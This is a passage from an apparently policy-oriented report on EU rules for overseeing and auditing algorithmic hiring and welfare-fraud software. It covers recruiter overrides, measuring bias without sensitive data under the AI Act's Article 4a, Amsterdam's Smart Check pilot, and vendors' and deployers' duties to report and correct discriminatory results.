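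The recruiters could hardly have done so by deliberately favouring women, since they could not see anyone's gender unless something in the CV revealed it. Kaya and Bogers suspect the software had learned old biases from the years when recruiters saw names and photos. The ratio was also higher at each stage that required closer attention. It was 0.73 among the candidates recruiters saw in a list, 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. This fits the idea that careful reading helps, but the study cannot prove it.

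It also measures only who received a message. Jobindex does not know whom employers hired, and an employer who meets the candidates may bring the bias back. The ratio also depends on the mix of vacancies, because it compares recruiters' choices with all available CVs rather than only those of suitable people. It was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executive managers.

### Why the results differ

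One likely reason is that only some of the reviewers knew things the software didn't. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the participants and the generic system had the same six facts about each applicant. Participants who departed from its recommendation could only weigh those facts differently, which left plenty of room for their preferences to influence the decision. The workers in Allegheny County, however, had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. An override based on a fact the software lacks has at least a chance of improving the decision.

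Whether reviewers can see a person's group probably matters too, but seeing it can either reduce discrimination or add to it. The Joint Research Centre showed participants each applicant's gender and nationality, and they acted on both. Recruiters at Jobindex saw neither names nor gender and reduced the software's bias. Some workers in Allegheny County, however, used their knowledge of a family's race to account for prejudice in reports. Hiding a characteristic stops reviewers from misusing it, but also from noticing that the software treats a group badly.

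The stakes also differed. A wrong choice cost the experiment's participants a few euros, while a child can die because of a child welfare worker's mistake. But high stakes do not guarantee fair overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges received risk scores. Judges overrode favourable recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Group discussion may partly explain the difference. Child welfare workers discussed cases with colleagues, and Grimon and Mills found that equity improved more where teams were bigger.

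Feedback is a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre felt the lack of feedback, but none of these studies compared reviewers who learned how their decisions turned out with reviewers who did not. The other explanations haven't been properly tested either, and the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

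The discouraging result seems more likely to apply to European hiring, unless the employer changes the recruiter's working conditions. A recruiter with 120 files a day reads the same CV as the software, works alone and rarely learns what happened to the people she rejected, so she is much more like a participant in the experiment than a supervisor in Allegheny County. If she could phone applicants and discuss doubtful cases with a colleague, she would have something to add to the score.

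### Telling recruiters when to override

The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues thought that they could judge applicants' softer qualities better than software could. They may be right, but an impression that someone would "fit in" is also an easy place for prejudice to hide. The logistics company could therefore tell its recruiters to override a score only for one of these reasons:

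- She knows a relevant fact that the software did not have, such as the bookkeeping an applicant did during a career break.
- The software has misread the file.
- The score depends on something that the company has decided should not count, such as the career break itself.

Recruiters follow their employer's priorities, so senior management should issue this guidance and state in it that the company wants unfair scores corrected even if that slows down hiring. A recruiter whose manager praises her only for filling posts quickly will probably conclude that speed matters more than correcting scores.

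The recruiter should also write down her reason and the fact behind it, in a sentence or two. A colleague can then check whether she applies the same standard to everyone. If "poor communication" appears mainly beside foreign names, the company should find out why. But written reasons are not enough by themselves. Supervisors in Allegheny County had to document their reasons before they could decide against investigating a "mandatory" case, and they still decided against it for about a fifth of the children with that label. The teams in Douglas County found an explanation for almost every score they disagreed with, and a prejudiced recruiter can do the same.

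### Counting overrides by group

The company should therefore also count recruiters' decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues list oversight of overrides among the improvements they want to explore. Suppose the recruiters change the software's selection in the earlier round of 1,000 applicants as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 300 of 600 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
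| Removed by recruiters | 15 of 300 (5%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Added by recruiters | 30 of 300 (10%) | 12 of 240 (5%) |
| Final selection | 315 of 600 (52.5%) | 156 of 400 (39%) |
| Total overrides | 45 of 600 (7.5%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |

The recruiters were twice as likely to add a rejected man as a rejected woman, and twice as likely to remove a selected woman as a selected man. A report that gave only the total share of scores overridden for each sex would miss this, because the totals were about the same. The recruiters' review lowered the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.80 to 0.74. Equality law applies to the final decision, so the company would have to answer for the lower figure.

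An analyst should therefore count additions and removals separately. One round is not conclusive, because the gap in additions is slightly more than twice its standard error and the gap in removals is slightly less. If both gaps persist over several rounds, the company should compare the recruiters' written reasons and have someone else reread a sample of the files.

Equal override rates are the wrong target if the software is biased. If the recruiters had added 5% of the rejected applicants and removed 5% of the selected ones in both groups, the ratio would have been 0.82, leaving almost all of the software's gap in place. If the software deducts points for career breaks, a good recruiter will add more women than men. The analyst needs to judge whether the overrides move the result closer to what the company can justify, and the reasons on file help her do that.

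*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. If five recruiters share the 73 overrides in the table, each has made about 15, too few to separate prejudice from chance. The company could add up each recruiter's figures over a year and assign files at random, so that differences between recruiters do not simply reflect which applicants they were given. It should discuss early figures with recruiters rather than use them to discipline anyone, or recruiters will learn that it is safest never to override.

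The analyst needs to know which applicants are women to do any of this, but the Jobindex example suggests that recruiters may decide more fairly if they don't know.

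## Can bias be measured without collecting sensitive data?

The logistics company can meet both needs by keeping each applicant's sex in a file that the analyst can open and the recruiters cannot. This is fairly easy for sex and age, which are ordinary personal data. It is harder for ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, because the GDPR treats them as special category data and in principle bans organisations from processing them. The equality directives forbid discrimination on all six grounds, so the company can be liable for disadvantaging an ethnic minority even though the law restricts the data that would reveal the disadvantage.

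Software that does not use ethnicity as an input can still be biased against an ethnic group. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example modelled on a real Dutch audit. An agency uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. These criteria do not include ethnicity, but they could be proxies for it. The agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnic origins.

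Asking for consent seldom helps. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum explain in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* that consent must be voluntary, and that someone applying for a mortgage may feel obliged to agree. A job applicant may feel much the same pressure.

### What Article 4a permits

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a. Under the text that the European Union published in July 2026, a provider may process this data only as far as is "strictly necessary" and only if it meets six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's other rules.

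| Condition | What it could mean for the hiring software's vendor |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | Try those first |
| Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection | Replace names with codes and keep the data out of other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Name two analysts, bind them to confidentiality and log each access |
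| No other party receives or sees the data | Give no copy to customers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date before starting |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Add them to the processing records that the GDPR already requires |

Van Bekkum infers from the Court of Justice's case law that strict necessity requires a provider to define precisely which biases it is looking for and choose the least intrusive method that works. The provider should also use a sample where a sample is enough. If a fifth of the applicants belong to a minority, about 1,200 files give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A vendor with 50,000 files would struggle to justify recording every applicant's ethnic origin for that purpose.

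### What changed for deployers

Under the old rule, an employer that bought hiring software could not rely on the exception. Article 4a(2) now extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The bias they look for must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The same six conditions apply.

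Unlike the old exception, Article 4a(2) is not limited to high-risk systems or to bias in the data used for development. The Netherlands' human rights institute told a Dutch dating app company that it had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but the company could not use the old exception to examine ethnicity because dating apps are not high-risk. The limit to development data could also have been a problem, since Van Bekkum points out that the app's bias may have come from its algorithm or from who its users were.

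For the logistics company, the change means that it may now compare the software's selection rates by ethnic origin, which the old exception did not allow. It still faces some legal difficulties:

- It needs an ordinary legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR as well as an exception to the ban. For providers, van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground was their legal obligation to examine data for bias. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a private deployer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. Applicants can then object, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.
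- The duty to delete the data suits an occasional audit better than permanent monitoring. The company could run an audit each year, keep the resulting counts and delete the individual records.
- It may not send the data to its vendor. The pooling of many employers' results would have to work with totals, such as how many applicants of each group the software selected, in groups large enough that nobody can identify a person.

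The vendor may have a narrower permission to use sensitive data than its customers. Its part of Article 4a still refers to the bias checks in Article 10(2), which concern training, validation and testing data. Van Bekkum read the same reference in the old rule as excluding monitoring for bias once a system is in use, and thought the legislators had intended this. Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor its system after sale, but if Van Bekkum's reading still holds, Article 4a does not let the vendor break the results down by ethnic origin. The vendor could argue that records from use become testing data once it uses them to test the next version.

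Employers have no duty to look for a gap, and those that suspect a large one have the most reason not to, since applicants could use the figures against them.

### The dispute over the exception

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that processing such data is risky, but thought undetected bias may put more people at risk once a system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that harms people.

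The two bodies objected to the Commission's draft, which required only that processing be "necessary". The European Parliament also asked for strict necessity in a negotiating position passed by 569 votes to 45, and the legislators restored that standard. The legislators also added an example, as the two bodies had requested: software that scores applications for public permits or licences. They did not adopt the explicit condition that the risk of harm from bias in a system outside the high-risk rules be "sufficiently serious".

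The two bodies had also warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether the draft extended the duty to look for bias. The legislators responded with the sentence that rules out any duty. This settled the question but made it harder for deployers to find a legal ground.

EDRi and its partners reject the extension. They fear that it will make using sensitive data a normal part of AI development, especially if a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, adds further exceptions. They also distrust pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, because recent research shows that advanced AI tools can re-identify people. They also see a gap in supervision, since most of the Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category.

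The last objection seems the most serious. A company must write down why it needed the data, but outside the high-risk rules nobody routinely reads that explanation. Data protection authorities can demand it, but they first need a reason to ask. The counterargument is that bias is hard to correct if nobody can see it, and van Bekkum suggests that access to sensitive data might have prevented many past AI scandals. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum caution, however, that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can build a fair system with it.

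Much therefore depends on whether a company can find bias by less intrusive means. Article 4a requires it to consider them anyway.

| Method | What the company needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from names or postcodes | Applicants' names or addresses | It puts some people in the wrong group |
| Voluntary survey | Answers it can link to decisions | People who answer differ from those who don't |
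| Synthetic data or invented applicants | A realistic model of the applicants, or access to the software | Invented people may not resemble real ones |
| Trusted third party | A body that already holds the data | Its categories may not fit, and small groups give no usable result |
| Paired tests | Access to the software and realistic files | It misses bias that works through other details |

### Guessing from names and postcodes

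Suppose that 1,600 of 2,000 applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 400 to a minority. The software selects 50% of the majority applicants and 40% of the minority applicants. An analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group, so she guesses from surnames. She correctly identifies 320 of the 400 minority applicants but also wrongly assigns 80 majority applicants to the minority.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
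|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, in truth | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |
| Minority, in truth | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Majority, by surname | 1,600 | 792 | 49.5% |
| Minority, by surname | 400 | 168 | 42% |

The groups have exactly the right size, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5, because each group now contains some people who belong in the other. If *a* is the share of the presumed minority who really belong to it, and *b* the same share for the presumed majority, then

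measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1) = 10 × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 7.5 points

If the guesses were no better than chance, *a* and *b* would add up to 1 and the measured gap would be zero, however biased the software was. Even with these fairly good guesses, an alert set at eight points would not go off. The analyst would also need almost 80% more applicants to be as sure that the gap was real.

She could correct the result by dividing it by 0.75, but she can know that figure only if she has checked the guesses against some people's real ethnic origin. Van Bekkum suspects that a published method for doing without sensitive data also depends on such data, in a way that is not obvious.

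The formula also assumes that the people she misclassifies are selected at the same rate as the rest of their real group, which may not be true. If the software selects 35% of the minority applicants with recognisable surnames but 60% of the other 80, the minority's true selection rate is still 40%. But by surname she would find rates of 38% and 50.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. A surname test can therefore exaggerate bias against a minority as well as hide it.

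Published statistics for a postcode describe everyone who lives there, but the residents who apply to manage a depot may have a different ethnic mix.

Guessing people's sensitive traits instead of asking for them doesn't avoid the law either. In a 2022 judgment about declarations of interests in Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing special category data, because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A list of ethnic origins inferred from surnames would probably count as special category data too.

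### Asking applicants, or someone who already knows

A survey lets people say for themselves which group they belong to. This matters for ethnicity because the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finance* (2017) that no single criterion, such as country of birth, can determine it. But some people will refuse to answer, and refusals can distort the result more than wrong guesses about people's groups would.

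Suppose the company sends its survey after the decisions. Half of the majority applicants answer, whatever their result. Among minority applicants, half of the 160 who were successful answer, but only 30% of the 240 whom the software rejected. The responses therefore come from 80 successful and 72 rejected minority applicants, which gives a selection rate of 53%, against 50% for the majority. The survey shows a small advantage for minority applicants, when they actually had a ten-point disadvantage. The company should ask before it makes any decisions, so that the result cannot influence who answers, and store the answers where recruiters cannot see them. Some applicants will still suspect that their answer counts against them.

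A trusted third party could help measure bias without guessing people's ethnic origin or asking them for information they may refuse to give. A national statistics office, for instance, might link the company's list of applicants to its own records and return only the number selected and rejected in each group, so the company would never hold data on anyone's ethnic origin. Van Bekkum thinks providers are allowed to receive anonymised data from such bodies, although the ban on access by other parties rules out a general platform for sharing sensitive data.

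This seems the best option for a large employer where national law allows it. However, the office may record country of birth rather than ethnicity, and it cannot return results for groups so small that doing so would identify people.

### Synthetic data and paired tests

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. A provider can use them freely if nobody can trace them back to a person, but creating a realistic set usually requires a real sample, including the sensitive details. Van Bekkum therefore thinks a provider may need the exception to produce them. Synthetic data reduce how many people's real data the provider needs and how long it keeps that data, but they are only as accurate as the sample.

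A simpler option is to test the software on invented applicants. In a paired test, the company submits two files that differ in one attribute, such as a Dutch surname in one and a Turkish surname in the other, and compares the scores. This requires no data about real people. If the software always gives the same file the same score, a difference between the two scores cannot be due to chance, and the company needs more pairs only to learn how widespread the effect is. If the software's scores for the same file vary, the company must submit each file several times.

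Paired tests are good at finding direct discrimination, but they can miss indirect discrimination completely. If the software doesn't receive the surname, changing it won't affect the result, even if the software penalises a school or a gap between jobs that is more common among Turkish applicants. The analyst could change those details instead, but she would again need data about real people to know which group the penalties hurt.

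Changing only one attribute can also produce an unrealistic application. An applicant with a Turkish surname who attended a Turkish school and speaks Turkish may get a lower score than one with only the surname. A company should vary such details together as well as separately, although varying them together makes it harder to tell which one caused a difference.

### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

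Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to find and remove bias, largely using data it already held. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software meant to replace a caseworker's first judgement about which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing.

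The software used 15 characteristics, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age, so a paired test that changed only an applicant's nationality would have found no difference. The city instead compared outcomes by group. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would not fall more heavily on any group.

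The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
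| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those the model flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. As with COMPAS, the measures disagree because city staff labelled more non-Dutch than Dutch applications as worth investigating (about 60% and 47% by these figures). The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, every measure except the first would understate the bias against them.

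The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' choices, which few organisations do before introducing software. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

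To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among applications not worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the gap on the city's measure almost disappeared. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and parents, whom the city had not checked as a group, fared worse than before.

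The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already called for the experiment to end, arguing that profiling everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What came back in the pilot

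In 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

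Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

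The team could not rule out that the model was discriminating. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have settled the question but would have exposed more applicants to possibly discriminatory investigations. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

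The case supports testing systems in use, since the last test before the pilot had suggested that the problem was solved. It also shows that an organisation can check for some bias with ordinary data. Amsterdam could compare people by gender, age, nationality and parenthood without asking about ethnic origin. But nationality is a crude substitute for ethnic origin, because a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco may count as Dutch. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction could also leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

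With additional sensitive data, the city would still not have known which measure to equalise or how to keep the correction stable. When it abandoned Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers whose choices it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in the process.

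## Who must act when monitoring shows bias?

Amsterdam built its model, held the results and could stop the pilot. An organisation that buys its software seldom has all three advantages. At the logistics company, recruiters see files and an analyst sees selection rates, but only the vendor can change how the software scores a career break. Each of these organisations has duties under the AI Act once the figures suggest bias. It is less clear whether the people responsible for human oversight must examine such figures at all.

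### Two readings of Article 14

Article 14 can be read narrowly, as having overseers check outputs one at a time, or broadly, as requiring that they also be able to see how a system treats groups. The difference matters most to the vendor, because Article 14 governs what it has to build. The vendor may sell software that shows a recruiter one score after another under the narrow reading, but would also have to supply some view of results by group under the broad one, such as a screen with selection rates for men and women.

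Much of Article 14's wording fits the narrow reading. Reviewers must be able to interpret the output, avoid relying on it too much and override it "in any particular situation", and the two-person rule for biometric systems concerns single matches. Other parts of the Act do mention groups. Article 13, for example, requires the vendor's instructions to state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups. Legislators could easily have mentioned groups in Article 14 as well.

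Other parts of the article favour the broad reading. Under paragraph 1, people oversee the system itself while it is in use, not just its outputs. Paragraph 4 requires that they can monitor its operation for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and can stop it. A recruiter who sees only individual files would rarely have grounds to stop it. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent risks to fundamental rights, and a gap between equally qualified men and women often appears only when files are compared.

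The word "anomalies" gives the broad reading only limited support. If the software has deducted nine points for every career break since its release, the deduction is neither an anomaly nor unexpected. The vendor could also argue that nothing has malfunctioned, since the software does what it learned to do. The broad reading therefore depends mainly on the purpose in paragraph 2. It still seems the better reading, because otherwise overseers would have to protect people from discrimination without the figures that reveal it. But paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an employer with 20 applicants a year could hardly insist on ratios that would be meaningless for so few people.

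In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, by the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, considers whether someone could comply by watching only the overall results. In his example, software decides on employees' pay rises, and the overseer checks that the system keeps to a defined level of parity but reviews no individual decisions. He thinks this might satisfy the requirement that people can stop a system, if the point of stopping it is to prevent future errors. It would not satisfy the requirement that they can override outputs, at least where an output cannot be undone. For example, if software watches several thousand students during an exam and excludes those it suspects of cheating, a person would have to confirm each exclusion beforehand, because the student loses the chance to sit the exam. Where a decision can be reversed, he would accept a later review of the results that people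 challenge, ideally with periodic checks of other results.

A rejected job application falls in between, since the company can reverse the rejection only until it fills the post. On Wojdyło's approach, it would be safest for a recruiter to see every rejection before then. One recruiter with a quota of 120 files a day would need 17 working days to get through 2,000 applicants. Comparing selection rates takes an afternoon, but the company can't use the comparison to identify which applicants to reconsider. Wojdyło concludes that someone should always watch the system as a whole, and that most high-risk systems also need closer supervision.

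He also criticises the rules for deployers because no provision explicitly requires them to exercise oversight. Article 26(2) specifies only what kind of people they must assign it to. He infers the duty partly from Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions, since those instructions have to describe the oversight measures. The inference is convincing, but it makes the duty's scope depend on the instructions. If they describe only an override button, the deployer can argue that the Act does not oblige it to monitor results by group. Commission guidelines could settle both questions. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, the AI Office planned several sets for 2026.

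### Who sees what in a hiring system

The broad reading does not require the recruiter to do statistics. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as work that an organisation deliberately assigns, often to several people, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework has three layers, called real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Someone who finds a problem she cannot fix passes it to people in another layer who can. The layers consist of roles, so one person in a small company may have more than one role.

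They applied this to a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. One module transcribes the applicants' answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, evaluates them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score.

| | Hiring manager (real-time) | Technician (systemic) | Compliance officer (compliance) |
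|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Technical benchmarks, fairness measures and shifts in scores between groups | Problems that the others report |
| Judges | Whether the score is usable for this applicant | Whether the system works properly for groups | Whether a reported problem is a fairness issue |
| May | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself | Warn the others and stop the scoring | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a solution |

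A hiring manager who notices a crackling recording can ignore that applicant's score but cannot stop the scoring. The technician is better placed to see that people with a foreign first language lose points week after week. Article 14 assumes that overseers can halt the system, so an employer that copied this arrangement would have to make the technician or the compliance officer a formal overseer too, with the training and authority that Article 26(2) requires.

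While filling in the template, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. For instance, the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring, so each may wait for the other to do it. The template also leaves interventions to people's training and discretion and sets no threshold at which anyone must act. An employer could fix both problems by naming one person who decides and setting a threshold at which that person must act. The employer would still have to check whether this works, because the researchers filled in the template as an illustration and did not test it in a company.

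When a company buys its software, the technician's role may also be split between the vendor, whose staff understand the model, and the company, which knows who got an interview.

### From an alert to a correction

Suppose that in spring 2028 the logistics company uses software covered by the high-risk rules. After the software has screened 620 of 1,000 applicants, its monitor raises an alarm because the software has selected 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The following duties could then apply, according to the text compiled by Osborne Clarke.

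| Who | When | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | It has data relevant to the vendor's monitoring | Inform the vendor | None |
| Company | It has reason to think that the software, used as instructed, may present a risk | Inform the vendor or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
| Company | It has identified a serious incident | Inform the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
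| Vendor | It has reason to think that the software breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform customers | Immediately |
| Vendor | It learns that the software presents a risk | Investigate the causes, with the company if the company reported the risk, and inform the authority | Immediately |
| Vendor | A link between the software and a serious incident is at least reasonably likely | Report the incident to the authority | Immediately, and normally within 15 days |
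| Authority | It receives the report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
| Authority | It has sufficient reason to think that the software presents a risk | Evaluate the software | None |

The company's duty to suspend depends on what counts as a "risk". The Act takes its definition from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspections, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable". Neither law specifies how large a gap between selection rates must be to meet that test. However, the company needs only a reason to think that the software *may* present a risk, so it should not wait for proof of discrimination.

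The analyst should first check whether the gap disappears within each type of post, which won't take long if the log includes the post. If the gap remains and nobody can explain it, the company should suspend the software. That would be easy in this example, because one recruiter could read the remaining 380 applications in just over three days. If the software instead finished the round at the same rates, about nine women would miss a place they would have had on an even-handed shortlist of the same length. An employer with 40,000 applications would find the decision much harder, and its recruiters might be biased too.

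The duty to suspend in Article 26(5) covers use in accordance with the instructions, so it does not literally apply if the company caused the problem by ignoring them, for instance by raising the minimum score from 60 to 70. In that case, the company would have to return to the instructions under Article 26(1). Article 26(5) also does not specify when a company may start using suspended software again. A careful company would wait until the vendor has explained the gap, then test the corrected version on past applications before using it on new ones.

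Article 20(1) requires the vendor to correct the software if it has reason to think that the software does not comply with the Act. A vendor that examined its data properly and met its own targets could argue that an unwelcome result is not a breach, so it has nothing to correct. Even then, Article 20(2) requires the vendor to investigate and inform the authority if the software presents a risk.

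Vendors of older software may have a reason to leave a bias in place, because a repair that significantly changes the software's design ends its exemption from the high-risk rules. Removing one deduction might not be a significant change, but rebuilding the model probably would be. Customers can still press for a repair, since equality law already applies to them.

### When bias becomes a serious incident

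Under Article 3(49), a serious incident includes any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The ban on sex discrimination in employment is one such obligation. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the company waits ten days to pass on an alert, its vendor may have only five left to report it. If the company cannot reach the vendor, it must report the incident itself.

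Some incidents have shorter deadlines. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a cross-border breach that Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) distinguishes from a serious incident. A vendor that sells the same biased software to employers in France, Spain and Poland could therefore have two days to report instead of 15. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

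Article 20 requires the vendor to correct a breach immediately, but Article 73 requires it to inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The vendor should therefore save a copy of the model and the logs, inform the authority and then make the correction.

The hardest question is when anyone becomes aware of a breach. On the day of the alert, the analyst knows that there is a gap and that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on whether the employer can justify it, which a court may not decide for years. Starting the reporting deadline only at the judgment would make the report too late to help anyone, while starting it at every alert would send authorities many reports about harmless differences, such as men and women applying for different posts. A workable compromise would be to start the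 deadline when the company has looked for a legitimate explanation and found none, and to limit that search to perhaps ten working days.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance clarifying the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. Instead, it published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

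According to Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents counts a discriminatory selection procedure that uses AI and a flawed refusal of a loan as indirect harm. A vendor therefore could not avoid reporting merely because a recruiter made the final decision. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) adds that the draft links breaches to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include non-discrimination.

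The draft guidance is less helpful on bias that a system has had from the start. Misclassifications, falling accuracy and unexpected behaviour can be incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The deduction for career breaks causes no fall in accuracy, and it is a misclassification only if one already accepts that the women concerned were suitable. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The final guidance should state whether a stable, unexplained gap between groups counts as an incident.

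### What the authority can do with the report

The authority must pass a report about fundamental rights to the equality body and the other rights bodies on its country's list, and notify the Commission. If the authority evaluates the software under Article 79 and finds a breach, the vendor must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. An alert at one depot in Belgium could therefore lead to a correction that helps applicants in Portugal.

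A vendor that does not comply faces provisional measures, such as a ban on supplying the software in that country. Authorities in other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the software in their own countries. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification of the measure to decide whether it was justified.

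If the software depends on another company's general-purpose AI model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for it, but an employer has no comparable right. The Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Gaps between the vendor and its customer

The duties in the Act depend on the company and the vendor combining what each knows. The two can arrange some of this exchange themselves, in a contract or through the instructions for use.

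| Gap | What a contract or the instructions can do | What needs a regulator or a standard |
|---|---|---|
| The company has outcomes but no access to the model | Provide a test account, a list of the factors that lower a score, and a deadline for answering alerts | Fair terms for small customers who cannot negotiate |
| The vendor has the model but no outcomes | Require monthly counts of proposals and final decisions by group | A common format, and data from customers who refuse |
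| The law sets no limit for unacceptable bias | Set a ratio at which both sides investigate | A level at which authorities expect a report |
| The vendor's fairness measure does not convince the company's overseer | Require results on both measures | A minimum set of measures that every vendor reports |

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the vendor and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components, except for some open-source components. It does not require one between the vendor and its customers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for supplier agreements. Similar terms for customers would be useful because a company with 30 employees will probably have to accept the standard contract, while a large employer can demand a test account before it signs.

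Article 72 gives the vendor no right to its customers' data, but the vendor could include a requirement to send it the monthly counts in its instructions for use. Article 26 requires customers to follow those instructions when they use and monitor the system, so sending the counts would arguably become a legal duty as well as a contractual one.

The Commission's planned guidance on monitoring after sale could recommend a common format, but vendors would not have to follow it. The original Act required the Commission to set out a template and the contents of the monitoring plan in an implementing act, which would have bound vendors. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with a duty to issue guidance, including a template.

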